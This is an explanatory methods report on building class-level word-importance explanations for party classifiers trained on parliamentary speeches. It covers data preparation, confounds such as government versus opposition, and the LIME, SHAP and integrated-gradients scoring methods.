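# Class-level explanations for text classifiers: why word importance scores are hard to combine into a description of a political group

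## What it means to explain a class rather than a prediction

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns a text to one of several classes, such as spam or not spam. Political scientists train classifiers to identify a speaker's party from parliamentary speeches, partly because digitised debates now span decades and nobody can read them all. A classifier that tells two parties' speeches apart must have learned some difference between them, and political scientists want to know what it is. A *class-level explanation* is meant to describe what the classifier relies on across all the texts it assigns to a class, usually as a ranked list of words for each party.

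One way to make such a list is to use one of several existing methods to score how much each word in a speech moved the classifier's answer, then add up the scores over a few thousand speeches and sort the totals. The result is often misleading because of how classifiers turn words into answers.

### From words to a probability

A classifier learns from a training set, a collection of texts already labelled with the correct class. Speeches take little effort to label because the parliamentary record names the speaker and the party. The software first splits each text into *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that the model works on. For example, "unemployment" might be split into "un", "employ" and "ment". The classifier uses the tokens to compute a number for each class, then converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one, such as 0.7 for one party and 0.3 for the other.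 With two classes, it assigns the speech to the party whose probability exceeds 0.5. The probability is more informative than the label because it distinguishes a clear case from a near tie.

The simplest classifier in wide use is logistic regression. For text, its usual input is a *bag of words*, a count of how often each word occurs, without any record of the order. "Workers before profits" and "profits before workers" look identical to it. Every word j has a count xⱼ in the speech and a weight wⱼ that training has fixed, and the model computes

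z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where b is a constant and p is the probability of the first class. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, work through a film review, using six hand-made features in place of single words. Three positive words with a weight of 2.5 contribute 7.5, and two negative words with a weight of −5.0 contribute −10. The other features (among them the review's length and the presence of "no") and the constant bring z to 0.833, which the second formula turns into a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. With more than two classes, the model keeps a separate weight for every pair of word and class, and the class with the highest sum wins, as O'Connor (2024), in *Logistic Regression for Text Classification*, sets out.

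### Why the linear case is easy

In a logistic regression model, each additional occurrence of "taxes" adds the same weight to the score z, whatever else the speaker said. Sorting the words by weight therefore already gives a class-level explanation, with one party's words at the top and the other's at the bottom. *Class Explanations* (Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2023), a study of speeches in the Swedish parliament, uses logistic regression as its baseline partly for this reason.

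Even here the list needs some care, because a word's weight has a fixed effect on z but not on the probability. A word with a weight of 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 when z starts at 0, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 when z starts at 3. Each weight also measures the effect of a single occurrence, so a rare word can have a large weight and still determine the classification of very few speeches, while "also", with a small weight, slightly shifts the score of nearly all of them.

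Words that tend to occur together cause a more awkward problem. Suppose every speech used "labour" and "market" equally often. Then z would depend only on the sum of their two weights, and the pairs 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 5 and −3 would all give exactly the same predictions. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, but this does not make the split between the two words more meaningful. A penalty on the squares of the weights favours the even split, whereas a penalty on their absolute values is the same for 1 and 1 as for 2 and 0. O'Connor (2020), in *Logistic Regression Classifiers*, counts it as a strength of the method that it learns all weights jointly, so that correlated words do not count double. This helps prediction, but it also means that a word near the middle of the list may be as typical of the party as a word near the top, because its share of the weight went to a correlated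 word. Real words seldom coincide perfectly, but party vocabulary comes in clusters, so a weaker form of this problem occurs throughout the list.

### What a transformer changes

Many newer party classifiers are transformers, neural networks that process all the tokens of a text in relation to one another. The best-known transformer for classification is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe how it works in *Masked Language Models*. The model first learns a numerical representation of the language by filling in missing words in a large body of general text. Researchers then add a small classification layer and continue training on labelled texts, which is called fine-tuning. The original BERT has about 100 million parameters in 12 layers and accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so a long speech may not fit.

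Inside the network, each token is a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Every layer recomputes that vector from the vectors of all the tokens before and after it. By the last layer, "taxes" in a speech about cutting them and "taxes" in a speech about raising them have different vectors. The classifier's final step is often linear again, and its weights could be printed and sorted, but they apply to the 768 unlabelled coordinates of a vector that summarises the whole text. The much larger generative models behind chatbots also represent a word differently in each context, so using a newer model would not restore fixed word weights.

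One can still measure what a word contributes to a particular speech, for example by deleting it and seeing how far z moves. For logistic regression, the change is always the word's weight times its count. For a transformer, the change differs from speech to speech, and even its sign can change. Suppose that "taxes" adds 2 to the score of a centre-right party in a speech about tax cuts and subtracts 1 in a speech about tax rises. Over equal numbers of both, its average effect is +0.5, which is wrong for every speech. Because the transformer has no single number for each word, researchers have to construct one, and different ways of doing so produce different word lists. It is also unclear how a score in one text compares with a score in another, because the scoring methods treat each text in isolation (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019, *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for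 Black Box models*).

### Explaining a prediction, a class or a model

A *single-prediction explanation*, known in the literature as a local explanation, describes why the classifier gave one text its label, such as why it assigned a particular speech to the Social Democrats. A *class-level explanation* describes which features the classifier associates with the Social Democrats in general. A *whole-model explanation* covers the classifier's behaviour across all classes, for instance by ranking words by how much accuracy drops without them.

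Many authors call any explanation that goes beyond a single prediction "global", and Saynova (2023), in *Text Representations and Explainability for Political Science Applications*, gives the class question as her example of a global one. Grouping class explanations with whole-model explanations matters little when there are two parties, because evidence for one is evidence against the other. It matters more with eight, since a whole-model ranking could put "nuclear" near the top without showing which party's speeches the word distinguishes.

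An explanation of a single prediction can be accurate for that speech, but van der Linden and colleagues point out that it is unclear how far it applies to other speeches, even quite similar ones. A global explanation covers more speeches but is less accurate, because anything simple enough for a person to understand must leave out much of what a large network computes. A class word list, for example, summarizes thousands of speeches, each with its own pattern of effects, in perhaps a hundred words.

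### What the list is a list of

A word list headed "Social Democrats" could describe one trained classifier, what every classifier trained the same way would rely on, or the Social Democrats themselves. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) separate the same three targets in *xplainfi*, a software package for measuring feature importance: the fitted model, the learner (a training procedure and the models it produces from fresh samples of data) and the process that generated the data. They discuss how much a model's error grows without a feature. Word scores measure something slightly different, but the same distinction applies to them.

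For a single trained classifier, the question of which words it relies on has a definite answer, at least in principle, because anyone who has the file can change a speech and watch the output. But the answer depends partly on chance, because training starts from partly random numbers and shows the texts in a random order. A second run with the same speeches can produce a classifier that relies on other words. If "solidarity" ranks fifth in one run and disappears in the next, the first classifier relied on it, but classifiers of this kind do not in general. A claim about the training procedure therefore requires training the classifier repeatedly. *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2022) retrains the classifier many times and keeps the words that recur. The resulting list describes the *configuration*, meaning the language model, its settings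 and its training objective taken together.

A word can remain important each time a classifier is retrained and still be weak evidence about the party itself. Ministers answer questions and opposition members ask them, so a classifier trained on speeches from when one party governed will associate the vocabulary of answering with that party. Even an ideal predictor, one that gave the true probability of each party for any speech, would use that vocabulary. Burk and colleagues also caution that a feature's importance does not imply a causal effect. Using the classifier to draw conclusions about the party therefore requires evidence from outside it.

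Rönnqvist and colleagues draw a related contrast between *useful* keywords, which separate the classes in the data at hand, and *relevant* keywords, which reflect meaningful characteristics of the class. Some keywords are useful because of quirks in the sample. Whether one wants useful or relevant keywords depends on the purpose of the explanation. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes auditing a model, which calls for scepticism, from using it to learn about the world, which calls for some trust, and recommends several rounds of audit before drawing any scientific conclusion. A word list full of constituency names is valuable in an audit because it shows that the model relies on a shortcut, but it is close to worthless as a finding about party ideology.

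### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier computes, and *plausibility* is how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who is shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

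Party research is open to the same mistake, because its readers already know what parties are supposed to talk about. A list that begins with "tax cuts" and "enterprise" looks like a centre-right party even if the classifier sorted the speeches by something else. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human approval cannot establish whether an explanation reflects the model's reasons, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They add that people working better with the explanation than without it does not establish this either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model, although the highlighting does not show why the model made its predictions.

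No word list will be perfectly faithful, because it is a simplification. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of text. They also note, without endorsing the assumption, that explanations that score the parts of a text one by one assume each part contributes independently. Logistic regression on word counts satisfies this assumption exactly, but a transformer generally does not. The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely instead on indirect tests, whose results can differ between models or tasks.

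### Function words and content words

The difference between faithfulness and plausibility is most visible with small words. *Content words*, such as "taxes" or "unemployed", have a meaning of their own. *Function words*, such as "the" or "of", mainly express grammatical relations. *Stop words* are frequent words that carry little information for the task, so which words qualify depends on the setting. In the Swedish debates, Saynova and colleagues count the word for the Speaker of parliament as a possible stop word. They list adverbs among the typical content words but treat "also" as a stop word, while Rönnqvist and colleagues class all adverbs as function words. A comparison of how many function words two methods produce therefore depends on how each word is classified.

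A person who places a speech on the right will probably point to its call for lower taxes. A classifier may reach the same label through slightly different rates of "the" and "and", as Saynova observes, because it can detect statistical differences too small for any reader to notice. Those differences may reflect real habits of speech or come from one very talkative member. Deleting such function words from a list of important words makes the list more plausible, but also less faithful if the classifier depends on them. A reader can't tell from the cleaned list whether the classifier does.

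### The order of the work

Researchers first remove the most obvious clues to party from the speeches, then train a classifier. They score the words in individual speeches with a method such as LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients, and choose a rule, called an *aggregation*, to combine the scores into one list per party. Because words affect predictions together, researchers may also have to measure joint effects or replace single words with phrases or topics. They then test the explanation against the classifier and retrained versions of it. Finally, they need evidence beyond the classifier to decide what the list shows about the party.

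## Preparing speeches and a classifier whose party labels can be interpreted

Parliamentary transcripts contain many clues to a speaker's party that reveal little about political ideas. Members announce whom they speak for, thank their own ministers and attack opponents by name. A classifier will use any clue that improves its accuracy, and those clues can then appear in the word list. The list therefore depends heavily on how researchers clean the speeches and divide them between training and testing.

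### Masking names

The usual first step is *masking*, which means deleting names or replacing them with a neutral placeholder. Çöltekin, Kopp and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament*, masked party names in speeches from ParlaMint, a collection of transcripts from 29 national and regional parliaments. Otherwise a classifier could identify the party from any sentence that begins "I am speaking on behalf of". They did not mask the names of people, places or events, because a speaker's attitude to something like Brexit may reflect a real political position. They masked only the party names and abbreviations in ParlaMint's records, which omit some alternative names.

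Saynova and colleagues removed more from the Swedish debates, blanking party names and words an automatic tagger marked as referring to political people. They acknowledge that some references remained, and "left-wing government" came first in one of their lists for the Moderates, the main centre-right party.

Traces survive because politicians have many ways of referring to each other. *Text to ideology or text to party status?* (Hirst, Riabinin and colleagues, 2014) lists the ten words that most strongly marked each side in Canadian question periods. These include "opposite", "solicitor" and "Mulroney", the surname of a former Conservative prime minister. A filter for party names would miss all three. The placeholder can also be a clue, since a party that often names its opponents will have more placeholders in its speeches.

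Masking names usually lowers accuracy somewhat. In speeches from the European Parliament, where Hirst and colleagues left the names in, the top word for the Greens was "greens". They partly blame masking for the poor results of an earlier competition on similar data. The lost accuracy matters for prediction, but a political scientist learns nothing from a word list that identifies the Greens by the word "greens".

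### Selecting and cutting speeches

Much parliamentary speech is procedural. In the Danish transcripts used in *Government and Opposition in Danish Parliamentary Debates* (Navarretta and Hansen, 2024), the chair gave more than half of the speeches but spoke less than 7% of the words. Researchers normally drop the chair's speeches because they would add stock phrases for opening and closing debates to the word list for the chair's party.

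Very short speeches cause similar problems. Some of the Danish speeches that the classifier got wrong contained little more than "yes" or "thank you". Saynova and colleagues removed speeches under 50 words. Çöltekin and colleagues rejoined speeches that a single interruption had split, then removed those under 500 characters. In *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations*, Sulollari, Karan and Roth (2026) found that leaving out speeches of fewer than 30 tokens raised the F1 score for the Social Democrats from 0.55 to 0.62. (F1 combines the share of a party's speeches that the classifier finds with the share of speeches assigned to that party that are actually its own.) The gains were larger for some small parties, whose members give a higher proportion of formal speeches.

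Long speeches can exceed the token limit. Saynova and colleagues cut off everything after 512 tokens, so their lists could include greetings but no words from the later part of a long speech. The average speech in the Spanish training data of Çöltekin and colleagues has about 940 tokens, so a model with this limit would process little more than half of it. Sulollari and colleagues instead divided long speeches into chunks of 256 tokens, classified each chunk and averaged the probabilities. This method uses the whole speech, but it gives every chunk the party label, even one that contains only budget figures.

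Text length also affects accuracy. When Hirst and colleagues classified members of the European Parliament as left or right, accuracy rose from 62.3% with 267 words per text to 78.5% with 6,666. Scores from studies that use texts of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable.

### Balancing parties and people

The Swedish data contained 104,842 Social Democratic speeches and 62,160 Moderate ones, so a classifier could be right 63% of the time by always predicting "Social Democrats". Saynova and colleagues discarded speeches from the larger party until the classes were equal. Another option is to keep every speech and give those of the smaller party more weight in training.

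Class imbalance does the most damage to the word lists of small parties. Sulollari and colleagues' classifier, which covered nine Austrian parties of very different sizes, correctly identified only about 1% of the speeches by PILZ, a small left-wing party. About 95% of the speeches it assigned to PILZ came from other parties, so a word list drawn from those assignments would mostly describe the speeches of other parties.

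Even when each party has the same number of speeches, some members may have given far more of them than others. One Green member of the Finnish parliament gave more than 4,500 speeches between 2000 and 2021, enough for personal habits to look like party language. Çöltekin and colleagues therefore took at most 20 speeches from each speaker.

### Splitting by speaker and by period

If researchers divide speeches between training and test sets at random, most test speeches will come from people whose other speeches were used to train the classifier. It can then recognise a member's favourite phrases or constituency and infer the party from those. The classifier gets a good test score, but many of the words it ranks as important reflect members' personal habits. Hirst and colleagues point to an earlier study of the US Senate with accuracy of up to 94%, in which 44 of the 50 senators in the test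 set also appeared in the training data.

The remedy is to put all of a person's speeches on the same side of the split. Touché, an annual competition on analysing arguments, did so in its 2025 task on parliamentary debates. The organisers again capped speeches at 20 per person, and tested on 2,000 speeches by roughly 100 to 200 new speakers in each parliament (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Touché 2025*). Sulollari and colleagues likewise trained five classifiers and tested each on members whose speeches were not in its training data.

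Çöltekin and colleagues give some idea of how much the split matters. They trained a simple classifier to tell left from right and tested it both on random portions of the training data and on new speakers. With new speakers, its F1 score fell from 0.59 to 0.52 in Austria and from 0.57 to 0.51 in Italy, but barely changed in Britain or Sweden. They suggest that the separation of speakers may explain the Austrian drop. The effect varies so much that researchers need to check it for each parliament.

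Testing a classifier on another kind of text does not replace splitting the data by speaker. In *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*, Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers partly on speeches in the German Bundestag from 2017 to 2024, then tested them on tweets by Bundestag members. Accuracy reached 86% on tweets of at least 100 words, but many of those members had probably given speeches in the training data. The paper cites a 2013 finding that methods over 90% accurate on selected social media users can be only about 65% accurate on other users of the same network.

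Training a classifier on earlier speeches and testing it on later ones checks whether party vocabulary lasts. A classifier trained on three years of speeches may rely on the bills and scandals of those years, and a random split would not reveal this because the same events appear in the test set. A split by date is most informative if the government changed between the two periods.

### Government and opposition

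A party's role in parliament is the best-documented confound in party classification. Hirst and colleagues found it while trying to classify ideology in the Canadian House of Commons. They began with speeches from the 36th Parliament, from 1997 to 2000, when the Liberals governed and two conservative parties were in opposition. For each of 156 Liberal and 79 conservative members, they joined everything the person had said into one document, so that nobody appeared in both training and test data. They then used word counts to train a support-vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary that best separates two classes.

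The classifier did best on question period, where it correctly identified the party of 96.9% of members from the English record. But the words it relied on seemed to reflect members' roles more than their beliefs. "Hon", "member" and "we" marked the Liberals, whose ministers reply to "the hon. member" on behalf of the government. "Prime", from "Prime Minister", and "why" marked the conservatives.

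Hirst and colleagues then repeated the experiment on the 39th Parliament (2006 to 2008), in which the Conservatives governed and the Liberals were in opposition. A classifier trained on the new speeches again did well on question period, but several words had changed sides. "We" and "member" now marked the Conservatives, and "prime" marked the Liberals. Finally, they tested each classifier on the other parliament:

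| Trained on | Tested on | Question period | Debates | Always guessing the larger party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36th | 36th | 96.9% | 83.3% | 65.5% |
| 39th | 39th | 88.3% | 72.3% | 55.8% |
| 36th | 39th | 43.3% | 44.6% | 55.8% |
| 39th | 36th | 34.5% | 36.2% | 65.5% |

The classifiers failed on the other parliament, even though some members sat in both, which should have made the task easier. They may have learned the roles and so mixed up the parties, or they may simply have given nearly everyone the label of the larger party in their training data. The scores alone are not enough to tell which, because labelling every member of the 36th Parliament a conservative would also give 34.5%, and labelling every member of the 39th a Liberal would also give 44.2%.

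The words that switched parties and a further experiment are better evidence that roles matter. Hirst and colleagues added the left-wing parties, which were in opposition in both Parliaments, and asked the classifier to separate government from opposition. If it had relied on ideology, putting socialists and conservatives in one class should have greatly reduced its accuracy. In the 36th Parliament, accuracy in question period fell only from 96.9% to 95.6%. In the 39th, it fell by ten points in question period but by less than two in debates. Emotional tone also followed the role, with positive words marking whichever party governed, Liberal or Conservative.

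Some party language remained. When Hirst and colleagues pooled the two parliaments and kept only members who had sat in just one of them, the classifier reached 81.7% accuracy on question period, compared with 51.9% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from unmasked names, since "liberals" was among the conservatives' top ten words in both periods. In the European Parliament, which has no governing party in the same sense, the word lists also contained more recognisable ideology, such as "unions" and "equality" on the left and "competitiveness" on the right.

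These experiments used word counts from one country, but later work finds that government and opposition speeches also differ elsewhere. Navarretta and Hansen studied Danish speeches from 2014 to 2022 and counted expressions that make a statement less definite. Past-tense modal verbs such as "could" and "would" made up 0.44% of the words in government speeches and 0.57% in opposition speeches. Adverbs such as "maybe" and "probably" were also rarer in government speeches. The Social Democrats and the Liberals each spent part of the period in power and part in opposition, and the same differences appeared within each party when its role changed. A party that was mostly in opposition could therefore have "maybe" on its word list for reasons unrelated to its programme. *Affective Polarization across European Parliaments* (2025) found that opposition speeches were significantly more negative than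 those of the governing coalition in all six parliaments it studied.

To reduce the confound, researchers can choose years in which every party both governed and opposed, then sample equal numbers of speeches from each combination of party and role. Equal sampling matters because one party may have governed for most of the period. Some parliaments have no such years. The Austrian People's Party was in government throughout the 1996 to 2018 data of Sulollari and colleagues, so its word list can only describe the party in government. Coalition partners can also be hard to tell apart. The classifier in that study mistook several Social Democratic ministers for members of the People's Party, their coalition partner.

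### Accuracy as a measure of polarisation

Some political scientists use the accuracy of a party classifier to measure polarisation, the distance between the parties' positions. They reason that the easier it is to tell two parties' speeches apart, the further apart the parties are. They applied this to about 3.5 million speeches in the British House of Commons from 1935 to 2013, training new classifiers on Labour and Conservative speeches for each session. Accuracy was lowest during the Second World War, jumped when Margaret Thatcher took office in 1979, peaked in the late 1980s and fell under Tony Blair. This pattern matches the usual historical account. A more complex classifier raised the average accuracy from 0.74 to 0.80 without changing the pattern.

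Critics object that accuracy rises with anything that distinguishes the speeches, including role and personal style. For example, Labour and the Conservatives governed together from 1940 to 1945, so the contrast between government and opposition largely disappeared along with any ideological distance, and either change could have lowered accuracy during the war.

Defenders can argue that other clues don't distort comparisons between sessions as long as those clues stay roughly constant. That assumption is more plausible for two ordinary parliaments than for an ordinary one and a wartime coalition. Accuracy also had a correlation of only about 0.16 with the distance between the parties' manifestos. Accuracy measures how distinguishable the parties are, but calling this polarisation requires evidence about which words distinguish them.

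### Linear and human baselines

A simple linear classifier is worth training on the same speeches with the same split, because it is often nearly as accurate as a neural network. In the Danish work, logistic regression separated government from opposition with an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.77 for BERT. Accuracy in Sweden was also close, at 77% and 78%.

The Touché results for 2025 show the same pattern when the training and test data have different speakers. The best system at telling left from right used input from a large language model and averaged an F1 score of 0.660 across parliaments. Conventional classifiers using short sequences of words or characters scored 0.652, and a fine-tuned transformer scored 0.648. ECIR's *CLEF tracks presentations* (2026) lists four Touché tasks for 2026, none on parliamentary debates.

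A small gap implies that individual words or short phrases carry most of the information that either kind of model uses. The linear model's weights may then be enough to learn about the parties, subject to the previous section's cautions about correlated words. The neural network may still rely on different words, however. Two classifiers can both be right 77% of the time while making mistakes on different speeches, so researchers should also compare their predictions speech by speech. A large gap suggests that context matters. For example, logistic regression on the Austrian data tended to assign a Social Democrat's speech in favour of immigration to a right-wing party, apparently because the speech contained the word "immigration".

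A human baseline measures how much party information readers can find in the same text. Two annotators in the Swedish study identified the party in 58% and 56% of 100 speeches. The margin of error for a sample this small is about ten percentage points, so neither result is clearly better than guessing. Both annotators were far less accurate than the classifiers, as one would expect if the classifiers use differences too small for readers to notice. The comparison is fair only if people read the speeches with the same masking and cuts as the classifier.

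### A short checklist

- Mask the names of parties and politicians, then search the first word lists for nicknames, titles and other traces.
- Remove the chair's speeches and very short ones, and report how many each party loses.
- Divide long speeches into chunks instead of keeping only the opening.
- Balance the parties and limit the number of speeches per person.
- Keep each speaker entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.
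- Balance government and opposition speeches within each party, and test on a period with the roles reversed if one exists.
- Report a linear baseline and a human baseline on the same test speeches.

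## Scoring the words of a single speech

Scoring a word by deleting it and measuring the change in the classifier's output works poorly when a speaker repeats a point. If a member calls for lower taxes in five different ways, deleting any one of them may barely change the output, so all five would score near zero even though together they determine the label.

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, three widely used methods, score the words of a speech by comparing it with many reduced versions of itself. A positive score means the word moved the classifier's output towards the chosen party, and a negative score means it moved the output away. The methods differ mainly in what they substitute for a missing word, which can change how the words rank.

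### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A classifier that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost linearly around one speech, so LIME fits a simple linear model there and reads off its coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does with a text that has d distinct words:

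1. Draw a random number s between 1 and d, pick s of the distinct words at random and delete every copy of them.
2. Run the classifier on the shortened text and record its output y.
3. Repeat these two steps, by default until there are 5,000 shortened texts.
4. Give each shortened text a weight π, which is smaller the more words are missing.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the words still present.

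The fit chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)²

πᵢ = exp(−(1 − √(1 − sᵢ/d))² / 2ν²)

where zᵢⱼ is 1 if shortened text i still contains word j and 0 if it doesn't. The score of word j is βⱼ. The *bandwidth* ν controls how fast the weights fall. At the default of 0.25, a text that has lost a tenth of its distinct words has a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half has 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths has 0.02. The software often also limits the explanation to a fixed number of words, which leaves the rest of the speech without scores.

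This procedure deletes words from the speech and closes the gaps. *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its variants (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), notes that some versions insert a placeholder such as "UNK" instead. Both methods assume that the classifier's output on altered text indicates how it classifies the whole speech. This assumption is harmless for a classifier that only counts words, but more doubtful for a transformer, because the average altered text lacks about half of the speech's distinct words and is unlike anything in the transformer's training data. The survey lists unrepresentative samples and poorly fitting linear models among LIME's known problems.

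Mardaoui and Garreau checked LIME on classifiers simple enough that the right answer is known. If the output is 1 whenever "taxes" is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives "taxes" a score of 1 and every other word 0. They also studied linear models that use TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. There the score comes out as

βⱼ ≈ 1.36 × λⱼ × φⱼ

where λⱼ is the model's weight for the word and φⱼ is the word's TF-IDF value in that text. The derivation assumes a very large bandwidth, but experiments at the default setting, on a text with 29 distinct words, matched it well.

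They also found that, in one review, the score of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, and they know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. They prove that repeated runs converge on the same scores if the number of shortened texts is large enough, but the number that guarantees this grows with the ninth power of d, the number of distinct words, so doubling d multiplies it by 512. Fewer samples may well be enough in practice, but the theorem offers little assurance for a speech with several hundred distinct words.

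### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. Here the players are words and the winnings are the classifier's output. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a model's score for party A is 0 for an empty text, 0 for "cut", 0.2 for "taxes" and 1.0 for "cut taxes". One can build up the text in two orders:

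| Order | "cut" adds | "taxes" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "cut" first | 0 | 1.0 |
| "taxes" first | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.6 |

So "taxes" gets 0.6 and "cut" gets 0.4, which add up to the full score of 1.0. Deleting one word at a time would have given "taxes" 1.0 and "cut" 0.8, a total of 1.8, because the part of the score that needs both words would be counted twice.

For a text of n words, the Shapley value of word i is

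φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the output when only those words are present. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The second bracket is the change in the output when word i is added to S.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. They prove that, among all methods that approximate the output by a sum of word scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up exactly to the output (counting a constant for an empty text), a missing word must score zero, and a word's score must not fall if the model changes so that the word adds at least as much as before in every context. The scores are unique only once v(S)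 has been defined, and a classifier has no built-in output for a speech with missing words.

SHAP defines v(S) as the model's expected output over all texts that contain the words in S. Estimating this for every combination of words would take far more speeches than exist, so Lundberg and Lee offer shortcuts. One assumes that words are independent and fills the gaps with values from other texts, regardless of the remaining words. Another also assumes that the model is linear and fills the gaps with average values. The independence assumption is false for language, since "prime" makes "minister" very likely in a parliamentary speech. Software for text often deletes the words outside S or masks them with a placeholder, which is close to how LIME represents absence.

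Exact calculation is also out of reach. Twenty words already have more than a million subsets. One can sample random orders, or use Kernel SHAP, which is LIME's regression with different weights:

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The largest weights go to texts that are nearly complete or nearly empty. With ten words, a text reduced to a single word has 70 times the weight of a text reduced to five, whereas LIME's weights make nearly empty texts almost irrelevant. The formula gives infinite weight to the complete and the empty text, and this forces the scores to add up.

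LIME's weights don't have to add up to the classifier's output. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when a long speech contains all four of a particular set of words, and 0 otherwise. For a speech that contains all four, each word has a Shapley value of 0.25, and these values add up to 1. By Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas, LIME with a large bandwidth gives each word a weight of about 0.2, so the weights total about 0.8 and the remainder isn't assigned to any word.

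### Integrated gradients

LIME and SHAP need only the classifier's outputs. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also uses the network's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when one of the input numbers changes slightly. The gradient at the speech itself is a poor score because it is close to zero wherever the output has levelled off. The paper gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the entire rise. The gradient is also close to zero for a speech so full of slogans that the probability is stuck near 1.

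Integrated gradients therefore adds up the gradients along a straight path from a blank input, the *baseline* x′, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the classifier's output and α is the position on the path, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the speech. Software replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

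Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. The exact scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), so if the computed scores don't add up to approximately that difference, more points are needed.

For text, x holds the vectors that represent the tokens, and the usual baseline sets all of them to zero. Moving along the path scales up all the token vectors together. An all-zero vector isn't a word, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is not a valid text, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents a completely unimportant word. They also advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, but a party classifier's output for the all-zero baseline may be much higher. If it gives the Social Democrats a probability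 of 0.7 for that baseline, the scores account only for the difference between 0.7 and the probability it gives them for the speech.

Even with the same baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ. For example, a function might return the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and actual inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit, because it is always the smaller one along the straight path from the baseline to the actual inputs. Shapley values give each input half, because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. They still argued that integrated gradients was the only method to satisfy certain reasonable conditions, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution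 Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies, but these don't determine which baseline to use.

A model such as BERT represents each token with 768 numbers, and integrated gradients scores each number. Adding these scores gives a token score, and adding the token scores gives a word score. If "un", "employ" and "ment" score 0.1, 0.4 and −0.1, then "unemployment" scores 0.4. Averaging the token scores would give 0.13 and so penalise words that the software splits into several tokens, and these words are often long or rare. Adding avoids this and preserves the total.

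A common alternative is the length of the vector of 768 scores (the square root of the sum of their squares). In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) found that the length usually did better than a signed sum at picking out tokens whose removal changes the label. But a length is never negative, so it can't show whether a word counted for or against a party, which matters a lot for a party word list.

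| Method | What stands for an absent word | What this assumes | Do the scores add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The text with every copy deleted | The classifier treats damaged text much like natural text | Not in general |
| SHAP | An average over other texts or, in practice, a deletion or placeholder | The remaining words don't affect what could fill the gap, or damaged text is harmless | Yes, to the difference from the starting value |
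| Integrated gradients | A vector of zeros | Zeros carry no information about party | Yes, apart from a small numerical error |

### Why scores from different speeches are not on one scale

Suppose that "taxes" scores 0.10 in one speech and 0.05 in another. The difference may have little to do with the word, so the higher score does not necessarily mean that "taxes" mattered twice as much in the first speech.

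SHAP and integrated gradients divide a total among the words, and the total depends on how confident the classifier is. If the classifier gives a blank text a probability of 0.5, the word scores add up to 0.45 for a speech at 0.95 and 0.05 for a speech at 0.55. The average score per word also depends on the speech's length. A total of 0.45 averages 0.0225 per word in a speech of 20 words and 0.0011 in a speech of 400. Scoring z instead of the probability also changes the proportions.

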